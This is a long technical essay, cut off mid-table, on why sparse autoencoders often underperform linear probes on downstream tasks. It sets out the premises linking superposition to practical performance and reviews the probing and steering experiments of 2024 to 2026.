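# Weak downstream performance of sparse autoencoders and what it says about superposition

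## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and the premises that connect them to practical tasks

Superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving those properties overlapping directions in one shared space. This hypothesis led directly to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the internal states of the first in the hope of separating the overlapping directions. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that aims to explain what a trained network computes by studying its internal parts. In 2024 and 2025, several teams tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, where they often performed worse than much simpler methods. Whether those results count against superposition depends on the other assumptions needed to predict task performance from the hypothesis.

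### Activations, features and directions

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of m numbers for each token. This list is called the activation vector, written h, and can be pictured as an arrow in a space of m dimensions. In some layers, each entry in the vector is the output of a single neuron. Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, so studying such a layer one neuron at a time rarely works well.

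In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out an explanation that earlier interpretability papers had only suggested. It starts from features, which are properties that the network itself represents, such as "this text is in French". Features are hard to define precisely, and Elhage and colleagues tentatively defined them as properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.

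The next ingredient is the linear representation hypothesis, according to which each feature has a direction in activation space and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each scaled by its strength. With d features, strengths f₁ to f_d and directions w₁ to w_d, that gives

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d, or in short h = Wf,

where the columns of the matrix W are the directions. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words: taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, report a similar test on a vision model. The model's representation of an elephant plus its representation of a pink ball came close to its representation of a picture containing both. Over ten such examples the effect was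 statistically clear in the model's representations and absent in the raw pixels. There is also an engineering reason to expect directions. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can read off a feature in one step if the feature is a direction, and generally cannot otherwise.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. If the network represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others that are active, an error called interference. The arrangement is plausible because the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. The Welch bound gives a lower limit on the largest overlap between unit directions, and for 16,000 directions in 2,000 dimensions that limit is only about 0.02.

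Superposition would make neurons polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) already treated the two as related but distinct. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in which two features start on separate neurons and both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not overlap. The paper therefore defines superposition by two conditions on the features themselves. Their directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance.

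### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training ever produces such an arrangement, and they built a network small enough to inspect. Its input is a list of artificial feature values, each of them zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into fewer dimensions with h = Wf and then tries to rebuild it as

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

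Here Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction, b is a constant offset, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on sparsity, meaning how rarely the features are active. When all five were active all the time, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same network did not represent more features than it had dimensions at any sparsity.

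Overlapping features cause less error in a ReLU network than in a linear one. Suppose two features point in opposite directions. When only one is active, the readout of the other is negative, and the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. The overlap causes errors only when both are active, which at 80% sparsity happens on 4% of inputs. Dropping one feature would cause errors on the 20% of inputs where it is active. A negative offset b also lets the ReLU remove interference from small positive overlaps, though it slightly weakens the signals. In a purely linear network, overlapping features interfere whenever either is active, so representing extra features this way never reduces the overall error.

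This establishes that superposition can arise under training. Elhage and colleagues were plain that it was "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

### Three features in a plane

The smallest example with some geometry has three features in two dimensions, represented by unit directions 120 degrees apart. Each direction has an overlap (inner product) of −0.5 with each of the others, and this magnitude is exactly the Welch floor for three directions in a plane. If every active feature has the value 1, reading the activation along the three directions gives the following.

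| Active features | Readouts of features 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the ReLU removes all the interference and recovery is perfect. With two, both are recovered at half their strength, because each subtracts from the other. With all three, the directions cancel and the activation is identical to that of an input with no active features, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

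How much this matters depends on sparsity. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then two or more are active together on about three inputs in ten thousand, and all three on one input in a million.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

In the toy model one can look up the directions in W. In a trained language model nobody knows W or f, or even the number of features; there are only activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to infer the rest. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, an encoder turns the activation into a long list z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

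z = ReLU(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c.

Each entry of z is a latent. The columns of D are unit vectors, one for each latent, and together they form the dictionary. The list z is much longer than h, often by a factor of ten or more. The original recipe trains U, D and the two offsets to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …),

the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the latents. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any one token, and the constant λ sets how hard it pushes. Researchers report the result as L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Later designs change the penalty or do without it. The TopK version, for instance, simply keeps the largest few latents and discards the others.

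Researchers hope that each column of D lies along some feature's direction w and that the matching latent gives that feature's strength. Early evidence was encouraging. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) recall in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that sparse dictionaries compressed activations more efficiently than principal component analysis or random control directions, and that many latents each appeared to represent one recognisable concept.

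Even so, a latent is only a candidate for a feature, because the loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents and doesn't refer to the network's features. Greenspan and colleagues point out that the sparsity term adds a hypothesis beyond linear representation, which is that the network's own features are sparse in the same way.

In the triangle, suppose features 1 and 2 often occur together and otherwise only one feature is active at a time. The sum w₁ + w₂ is a unit vector pointing exactly away from w₃. An autoencoder with three latents along the true directions needs two of them, each at value 1, to reconstruct this sum, and incurs a penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with a fourth latent along −w₃ can reconstruct it with that latent alone, for a penalty of λ. If every encoder row is twice the latent's direction and every offset is −1, this second autoencoder reconstructs all the inputs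 without error. So the loss is lower with the fourth latent, though the network has no fourth feature. The latent for feature 1 still has exactly the right direction, but it now outputs zero whenever feature 2 is also present.

The size of a dictionary also doesn't show how many features a model has. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary with 34 million latents, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million ever fired. They also cite the release notes for Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, which include a warning that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features. Finding readable latents doesn't confirm superposition either, since dictionary learning can find interpretable directions without it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

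### Probes, steering and the AUC

A downstream task is one that a person can state and score without mentioning interpretability, such as deciding whether a text is in French or making a model stop discussing a subject. Researchers compare two kinds of classifier on detection tasks like the first.

A linear probe is trained on labeled activations. It fits a weight for each entry of the activation vector h so that the weighted sum is high on positive examples and low on negative ones. It is also called a dense probe because it uses the whole vector. It doesn't require a sparse autoencoder or any theory about features. A sparse SAE probe first passes the activation through the autoencoder, picks k of its thousands of latents, and fits a classifier on only those k values. With k = 1, the classifier is a threshold on a single latent.

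To steer a model, the experimenter adds a multiple of some direction v to the activation as the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, and observes how the output changes. With a sparse autoencoder, v is a column of D. The simple baseline for v is the average activation on texts that show the concept minus the average on texts that do not, which again requires only labels.

Researchers usually evaluate classifiers by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. Changing the scores without changing their order does not affect the AUC.

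### Six premises

Klindt and colleagues describe three steps from superposition to interpretable codes: the network represents its features linearly, sparse coding extracts them, and a measure of interpretability checks that they match human concepts. Even the first step has a gap. Shi and colleagues observe that the identifiability theorem behind it assumes as many dimensions as features, but in superposition there are more features than dimensions. Predicting performance on a downstream task requires further assumptions, because the sparse autoencoder has to outperform a baseline. The full argument has six premises.

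1. Superposition. The network represents more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions from which their values can still be read back.
2. Format. Each feature is one direction with a scalar strength.
3. Recovery. The trained sparse autoencoder finds those directions, and its latents fire when the features are present.
4. Concept match. The label that defines the task is a simple function of a few features.
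5. Selection. Whoever builds the classifier or the steering vector picks the right latents.
6. Advantage. Relying on a few features works better than a dense direction fitted to the activations.

If all six premises hold, the sparse autoencoder should win. If it loses, at least one premise is false, but the loss alone does not show which. Philosophers of science have long argued over how to decide which premise to reject in such cases. They call the extra premises, of which there are five here, auxiliary assumptions. The prediction can be uncertain even when each premise is likely. If the six are independent and each holds with probability 0.9, the probability that all hold is 0.53.

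This logic matters because each auxiliary assumption can fail even in a network where superposition is real.

### How each assumption can fail while superposition is true

The format premise is separate from superposition. Superposition is defined in terms of directions, but a claim of superposition covers only the features that have them. Shi and colleagues adopt a distinction between a weak claim, that some concepts are linear, and a strong one, that all are, and observe that superposition needs only the weak claim. A model could hold thousands of linear features in superposition and also arrange the days of the week around a circle. A dictionary of single directions would need several latents to cover that circle, each responding to one arc, so a classifier limited to one latent would have information about only one arc. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, which appeared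 the same year as the toy model, identified the one-direction assumption as its main difference from Elhage and colleagues.

The triangle with its spurious fourth latent already shows that recovery can fail when superposition is exact, since the latent for feature 1 still misses inputs that contain the feature. The encoder causes further problems. Superposition looks decodable because of compressed sensing, which mostly concerns a solver that knows the directions in advance and searches for the sparsest combination that explains h. Such a solver needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to the number of active features. Shi and colleagues compare this with a single fixed linear map that must read every combination, for which the number of dimensions needed grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. A standard sparse autoencoder adds only a cut-off to a linear map,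 computes each latent once, and has to learn the directions as well. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that this single pass limits which concepts the tool can extract, and proposes an encoder based on matching pursuit, which finds a direction that fits, subtracts it, and repeats the search on what is left. If that is right, the limitation comes from the encoder and would persist even if the network followed the superposition hypothesis exactly.

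Concept match concerns the task, not geometry. People choose labels for their own purposes, so a label may not match any feature that a language model learned by predicting text. The label "this argument is misleading", for example, may have no feature of its own, only many weak cues. An extreme case is a label defined as the majority vote of 101 independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time. A latent that perfectly recovers one of these features predicts the label 54% of the time. The sum of all 101 features always determines the label, and a linear probe can compute that sum. A sparse probe does badly because it uses only a few of the features.

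Choosing the right latent is also difficult, because an irrelevant one can match a small set of labels by luck. If a dictionary had 16,384 latents unrelated to the task, each firing at random on half of the examples, about sixteen would match ten labelled examples perfectly. Any of them could beat the correct latent if that one made a single mistake. With twenty examples, the expected number of perfect matches drops to 0.016. Real latents fire far less often, which changes these figures more than the conclusion. Steering poses a different problem. A unit that detects a concept need not control it, so the texts that activate a latent give evidence only about detection. Shi and colleagues describe a study of single neurons that respond to French text, in which removing one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

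The remaining premise is that a sparse autoencoder will beat a dense direction such as a linear probe. Superposition does not imply this, but it is the premise most easily mistaken for a consequence of superposition, because interference does hurt linear readouts. For d independent features with equal variance in m dimensions, any linear readout leaves a total error of at least d − m times the variance of one feature. In the triangle example, that is a third of the total variance. A ReLU decoder can do much better when features are rare.

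But the bound applies to recovering feature values, and a classifier only has to rank inputs. In the triangle example, a linear probe can test for feature 1 by reading out along w₁. The readout is 1 when only feature 1 is active, 0.5 when one other feature is also active, and 0 when all three are active. When feature 1 is absent, the readout is 0 for the empty input, −0.5 with one other feature and −1 with both others. The probe therefore ranks every case correctly except the full and empty inputs, which no classifier could separate because they have the same activation. It classifies as well as possible even though superposition prevents it from recovering a third of the variance in the feature values.

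When more features are packed into the plane, a nonlinear decoder can have an advantage over a linear readout. In the pentagon, the linear readout of feature 1 is about 0.19 when it occurs together with a feature two places away, and about 0.62 when it is absent but both its neighbours are active. The readout is therefore higher in the case where the feature is absent. No other direction gets all such cases right, but a nonlinear decoder could. The advantage arises on inputs where several overlapping features are active together, and the sparsity that makes superposition worthwhile also makes those inputs rare.

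Ties aside, a single ReLU latent cannot rank inputs better than the best dense direction. Its value is a linear score with negative values set to zero, which can create ties but never reverses the order of two inputs, so the dense direction given by its own encoder row ranks them just as well. Any advantage must come from combining several latents or from the difficulty of finding the best dense direction. The second possibility is the more serious. A dense probe has to fit thousands of weights and may fit them badly when labels are few or wrong, while an autoencoder has already learned its latents from unlabelled text. This is a sensible reason to expect sparse probes to help in hard conditions, but whether they do depends on the data and the fitting, and superposition does not settle that either way.

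An older comparison suggests some caution about that bet. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues compared sparse, non-negative word vectors with dense ones from a standard matrix factorisation. The sparse vectors raised precision from 46% to 92% on a test of how easily people could interpret individual dimensions, but the two kinds of vector performed about equally well at predicting human behaviour and brain scans.

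## Probing experiments: sparse autoencoders against linear classifiers

Probes built on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should have their best chance when labelled examples are few, because they may need far fewer examples than dense probes. There are roughly (16,384/16)¹⁶ ways to choose 16 latents from a dictionary of 16,384, and the number of examples needed to pick one option grows with the logarithm of the number of options. As a rough estimate, the sparse probe therefore needs 16 × ln(1,024), or about 111 examples. A dense probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, has 3,584 weights to fit. With fewer examples than weights, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit to the training data is weak evidence that the probe will work on new data. By this estimate, the dense probe needs about thirty times as many examples as the sparse one.

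The comparison is unfair to dense probes because practitioners train them with an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights and discourages the extreme weights usually needed to fit random labels. With this penalty, the distance between the two classes matters, and the number of dimensions may not matter at all. The perceptron, one of the oldest methods for fitting a linear classifier, illustrates this. Suppose that no activation vector is longer than R, and that every positive example projects to at least γ along some unit direction and every negative example to at most −γ. The perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, in any number of dimensions. If γ is a tenth of R, the limit is 100 mistakes, about the same as the count for the sparse probe. Consistent with this, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports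 that 100 labelled examples per class were enough to fit a linear direction for harmful intent in each of 12 models.

A more recent argument for sparse methods concerns how many dimensions they need, rather than how many labels. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that recovering a million features, of which 100 are active at once, takes about 920 dimensions with sparse coding and about 20,000 with a linear readout. A typical model has about 4,000, which is enough for sparse coding but not for a linear readout. Like the earlier bound on linear readouts, this result applies to recovering feature values, not to ranking inputs by one label.

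### The test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested the expectation on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, some chosen to be hard. The tasks include telling whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence logically follows from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each text, they took Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activation at the last token and ran it through public sparse autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents.

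They averaged each latent over the positive training examples and over the negative ones, then kept the k latents with the largest absolute difference between the two averages. They then fitted a logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, on those k values, with k set to 16 or 128. This selection rule can rank a poor latent above a good one. A latent that outputs 1 on every positive example and 0 on every negative one classifies perfectly and has a difference of 1. A latent that outputs 10 on 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives, and 0 on the rest, is nearly useless but has a difference of 2. When k is 16 or 128, both will often be selected, so the problem is worst for very small k.

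The team trained five baselines on the raw activations: logistic regression (the dense probe), logistic regression on the main directions of variation, a nearest-neighbour classifier, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They tried ten settings for each.

If a researcher trains dozens of SAE probes and reports whichever scores best on the test data, the best score will be too high, because some probes score well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues dealt with this by imitating a practitioner who has a "quiver" of methods, picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. They ran this procedure once with the five baselines and once with SAE probes added, and compared the two test scores. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh, the paper's two lead authors, write that SAE probes at first seemed to win on some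 very noisy datasets. But once the team had to choose between methods on validation data, they could not reliably tell when to prefer the SAE probe. Subhash and Josh had already published an optimistic post based on their early results, and they later added a note that the results were now "substantially more negative".

Under standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Adding options can lower the score because a probe sometimes does best on the validation data by chance, which is more likely with several SAE probes to choose from. The team acknowledged this disadvantage, but SAE probes also did worse when it compared the best probe of each kind directly. It had expected this result, since a sparse autoencoder discards some information and a dense probe trained on plenty of balanced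 data should already perform well. A replication on Llama-3.1-8B, with different sparse autoencoders, also found no significant advantage, though SAE probes had a clearer lead on a few datasets than they had on Gemma.

On almost every dataset, the SAE probe improved as k grew, usually gradually. If each label depended on one or two well-recovered features, accuracy should jump when the right latents are included and then level off. A gradual rise is equally consistent with a failure of concept match, where the label is spread over many features, and a failure of recovery, where the autoencoder has divided one feature among many latents.

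### Scarce, unbalanced, noisy and shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested conditions in which dense probes should struggle. They trained on as few as 2 examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. Because flipped labels also corrupt the validation data that the quiver method depends on, they tested label noise by comparing logistic regression directly with one SAE probe of 128 latents. In all three regimes, SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. The quiver method selected SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, and its tie-breaking rule favoured them at the smallest training sizes, but they didn't score better on the test data.

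Of the six premises, advantage is the one that the scarcity result bears on most directly. Every training set had fewer examples than the 3,584 weights of a dense probe. Judging by that count alone, dense probes should have done badly throughout. They did not, and they mostly lacked the weakness that sparse probes were supposed to exploit. Sparse probes might still have won with better latents, so the recovery premise may also be at fault.

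The fourth regime was covariate shift, in which the test inputs differ in kind from the training inputs. The team took probes trained on unaltered data for eight tasks and tested them on 300 altered examples per task. They translated some texts, changed the form of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others, and used existing harder versions of two tasks. Logistic regression generally held up better than the SAE probe.

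The failure is clearest in the task of detecting the phrase "living room" in a text. One latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on French translations. When the phrase was translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one. A latent whose automatically generated description mentioned laboratory equipment did slightly better on the French test, with an AUC of 0.65.

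The AUC can't show whether the autoencoder failed to recover Gemma's feature or the tested concept doesn't match that feature. If Gemma has one feature for living rooms in all languages, the autoencoder has captured only its English part. But Gemma may instead have a separate feature for the English phrase, in which case the latent could be exactly right and the French test covers a broader concept than the feature.

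The probe might also have failed because it picked latents that matched the training data by coincidence. To check, the team had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were for each of three shifted tasks. Cutting the probe from eight latents to the most relevant one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a question-answering task. It did not help on the third task, recognising politicians, which seems to require all eight. These gains are small compared with the losses caused by the shift, so poor selection explains only a little of the failure, at least on these tasks.

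The team used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there, which favours the baselines. A commenter on Subhash and Josh's post argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder could lose this way, because the model may have no feature close to the label at a given layer, and this hurts a probe limited to k latents more than a dense one. In reply, the team agreed that the choice favours dense probes somewhat but expected the effect to be small. Repeating the test with the layer chosen separately for each method would show how much it matters.

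The paper also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using a smaller Gemma model. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. These designs had reduced reconstruction error, the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality, so Subhash and Josh concluded that this measure may be a poor guide to usefulness. This is a reason for caution about the recovery premise, because lower reconstruction error need not mean that an autoencoder's latents are closer to the model's features.

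### Finding faults in the data

Latents come with readable descriptions, so they might be useful for checking what a classifier has learned. In a task to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with an AUC of 0.82 that fired mainly on punctuation. The AI-written examples more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a probe could do well without detecting anything about authorship. Another latent tracked text length. It separated short passages from long ones perfectly and reached an AUC of about 0.99 on three tasks about the topic of news articles.

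The team then looked for a way to make the same discoveries without a sparse autoencoder. They ran the dense probe for the human-or-AI task over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that most of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation marks. The spurious pattern was just as visible in the dense probe. Subhash and Josh still found latents considerably easier to work with, because public tools already supply their descriptions. They also expected this method to miss a spurious pattern that was only the second or third strongest in the data. The convenience of latents doesn't show that they contain anything a dense probe lacks.

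The most favourable result for sparse autoencoders came from a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models marked 25% of the labels as wrong. Logistic regression also turned up mislabelled sentences. But when the team trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them on the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was the most accurate, followed by the probe with 128 latents, with logistic regression well behind. A threshold on one latent can barely fit the errors in its training labels, which is how sparse probes were expected to help. Over all the sentences, with corrected labels, the classifiers were about equally accurate, so the single latent must have made more errors than the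 others on the sentences that were labelled correctly.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests detectors of malicious prompts on data from sources absent from their training data. It reports that classifiers built on SAE latents also rely on spurious patterns in the data they were trained on.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a closer study of a single task, recognising when a user's prompt asks for something harmful. The label depends on what the user wants, not on whether the model complies. The researchers used the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, again at layer 20, with 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 examples from a different distribution. The last group came from other collections of prompts and included disguised harmful requests, and harmless ones made to look harmful, in ways that did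 not occur in training. The team expected sparse probes to do relatively well on these examples, because a probe with few latents should be less able to fit incidental patterns.

The dense probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. Probes with a single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Probes with 5 to about 20 latents came close to the dense probe on data like the training data, but their performance dropped distinctly more than the dense probe's on the shifted data, which is the reverse of the prediction.

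The team suspected that the public autoencoders were a poor match for the task because their training data contained no real conversations with the chat model. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on such conversations closed about half of the gap to the dense probe. Only the autoencoder changed, not the model or the labels, so this result is relevant to recovery. Training new autoencoders on chat data from scratch did no better than fine-tuning, and adding the task's own prompts to the fine-tuning data didn't help either.

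They also chose latents in two ways, by mean difference and by a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful latents to zero, and got similar results. A poor selection rule is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although both rules use the same labels and could miss the same latents.

The most informative experiment compared two dense probes, so no latents had to be selected. The team trained one probe on the original activation h and the other on ĥ, the autoencoder's reconstruction of h. If the probe on ĥ does worse, the autoencoder must have discarded or distorted information useful for the classification. The cause cannot be the choice of latents, a limit on their number, or a label that depends on many features, because a dense probe on ĥ can draw on every latent at once. The table gives the loss in AUC from using ĥ in place of h.

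| Autoencoder | Training data | Test data, same distribution | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (Gemma Scope) | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On the shifted data, the dense probe on h misranks about one positive-negative pair in a thousand. Using the public autoencoder's reconstruction instead of h raises that to about one in twenty. The reconstruction kept enough information to classify familiar prompts but lost some of what carries over to unfamiliar ones. This is the clearest probing evidence against the recovery premise, but it doesn't show why the information is missing. The dictionary may lack some directions, or part of what the model represents may not take the form of single directions, in which case the dictionary's format could not capture it.

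Two limits of the study worked against sparse autoencoders. First, the dense probe scored 0.999, so a sparse probe could at best have matched it. Second, the team had already used latents to clean the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it separated them well because only the harmless collection contained questions. Removing this and similar differences probably helped the dense probe on the shifted data. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think simpler methods might have found the same faults.

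They also left open whether Gemma represents harmful intent as one concept at all, and a dense probe's success does not settle that. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, the direction fitted at the last token was nearly perpendicular to the one fitted to each dimension's maximum over all tokens, even at the same layer. Removing the first direction from the activations left the second almost intact. A probe can therefore find a direction that classifies well without finding a feature the model uses, and a sparse autoencoder that recovered every true feature might contain no latent for harmful intent. The probing experiment was one reason the DeepMind team deprioritised its research on sparse autoencoders.

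### Results in favour of sparse autoencoders

Some earlier evidence had pointed the other way. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) reported preliminary results from experiments at Anthropic on detecting prompts related to biological weapons. The team trained classifiers on synthetic prompts, using each latent's maximum activation over all the tokens of a prompt (max-pooling). Classifiers built on latents did about as well as those built on raw activations, or slightly better, on synthetic test sets, but slightly worse on prompts written by people.

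The largest difference appeared on a test set of translated and encoded prompts, where the AUC was 0.96 with the latents and 0.90 with the raw activations. The advantage premise predicts this benefit, and it appeared on the kind of shift where the "living room" latent failed. But the two experiments differ in many ways. The Anthropic classifier could use the whole dictionary, and 90% of that dictionary's training data came from biology, so it may well have better latents for the task than a general dictionary.

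Kantamneni and colleagues did not have the data to rerun the experiment, so they questioned the baseline. Max-pooling makes sense for latents, because it records whether a latent fired anywhere in the text, but much less sense for the raw entries of an activation vector, which usually have no meaning of their own. The maximum for entry 1 may come from the third token and the maximum for entry 2 from the ninetieth, so the pooled vector mixes entries from unrelated activations.

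A fairer baseline must let the dense probe weight some tokens more than others. The attention probe does this with two learned vectors, q and v. The dot product of a token's activation with q determines the token's weight, and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The dot product of the same activation with v gives the token's score, and the probe outputs the weighted average of the scores. If the evidence for a label is in one phrase early in a long prompt, the probe can put nearly all its weight on that phrase.

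The results depended heavily on the choice of baseline. When both methods used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. On a random sample of 60 datasets, max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. That figure fell to 8.7% when both methods could use either last-token or pooled versions and the baselines included attention probes. More than half of the apparent gain therefore came from using the whole text. Attention probes matched the SAE probes on most datasets, but not all. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier. The result for translated prompts remains a single favourable case that nobody has tested against an attention probe on the same data.

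They also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and it performed about as well as the classifiers on latents and on raw activations. They suggested that the penalty on latent size makes latents systematically too small, which leaves a scaled-down copy of each feature in the residual. If so, the dictionary could still contain the relevant directions. But because the residual classifier did about as well, a latent's usefulness for classification cannot show how much of the relevant information the autoencoder has captured.

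Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported a more consistent advantage. They summed each latent over all the tokens of a text, set the result to 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on all the latents in the dictionary. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are positive with the share of positive texts that the classifier flags. On one task, detecting toxic text in several languages, the full set of latents scored 0.85 to 0.90, last-token activations 0.80 to 0.85, and a small set of latents chosen by mean difference 0.75 to 0.80. In tests of transfer between languages, the full set had the best peak scores, but small sets chosen by mean difference had a higher average and varied less.

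This method uses tens of thousands of inputs, so unlike a sparse probe, it needs no selection and does not require the label to match a few features. A win would support the idea that the latents preserve useful information, and perhaps that passing activations through a large nonlinear dictionary helps a linear classifier, but not that a few readable latents are enough. The neural baseline also used only the last token, while the latents came from the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same conversion to zeros and ones in their own pooled experiment, and it made the SAE probes worse.

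Pooling probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that both papers tested pooled latents, and that they also differ in their classifiers, the latents they use and their baselines. Gallifant and colleagues also call for further work on why the findings differ. The obvious next experiment would be to try an attention probe on their toxicity data.

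### Follow-up work in 2026

Later papers have reused much of the protocol. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses the 113 datasets to benchmark new autoencoder designs, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) selects latents by the same mean-difference rule when it compares SAE probes with linear and attention probes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reproduced the gap between SAE latents and supervised probes on artificial activations with known features. Because the labels in that benchmark are the features themselves, a mismatch between the two cannot explain why the latents do worse.

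Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the sparse dictionary but replaced the autoencoder's single-pass encoder. They learned the dictionary by classical sparse coding and, for each input, searched iteratively for the few directions that best explained the activation. On a standard set of probing tasks with Pythia-70M, a very small language model, this was the only unsupervised method that beat a probe on raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B it beat TopK autoencoders on all eight datasets, but this result is weaker because it doesn't include a comparison with a probe on raw activations. The model and labels were the same for the methods compared, so the improvement must come from how the method finds and reads its directions. At least part of sparse autoencoders' shortfall on these tasks therefore comes from poor recovery, which a different sparse method can improve.

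## Steering, concept detection and unlearning experiments

Choosing a latent for steering or unlearning requires a stronger assumption than choosing one for probing, because a latent that detects a concept does not necessarily cause the model to express it. Researchers still usually choose latents by which texts activate them.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods at two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of the four layers, it used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website where a language model has written a short description of each latent in the Gemma Scope autoencoders. Each concept therefore had a latent that supposedly represented it, which should have favoured the sparse autoencoder.

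In the steering test, the model answers ten ordinary instructions per concept while the experimenter steers it towards that concept. The experimenter uses five of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other five to evaluate it. A second language model, the judge, gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for whether it contains the concept, whether it addresses the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which is zero if any rating is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, for example, amplified a "China" latent and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model recommended the sights of Beijing. The judge rated the answer 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

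In the detection test, each method ranks passages by whether they contain the concept. Some negative passages use a word related to the concept, but in a different sense. The table gives averages over the four sites for six of the methods.

| Method | Source of the direction | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
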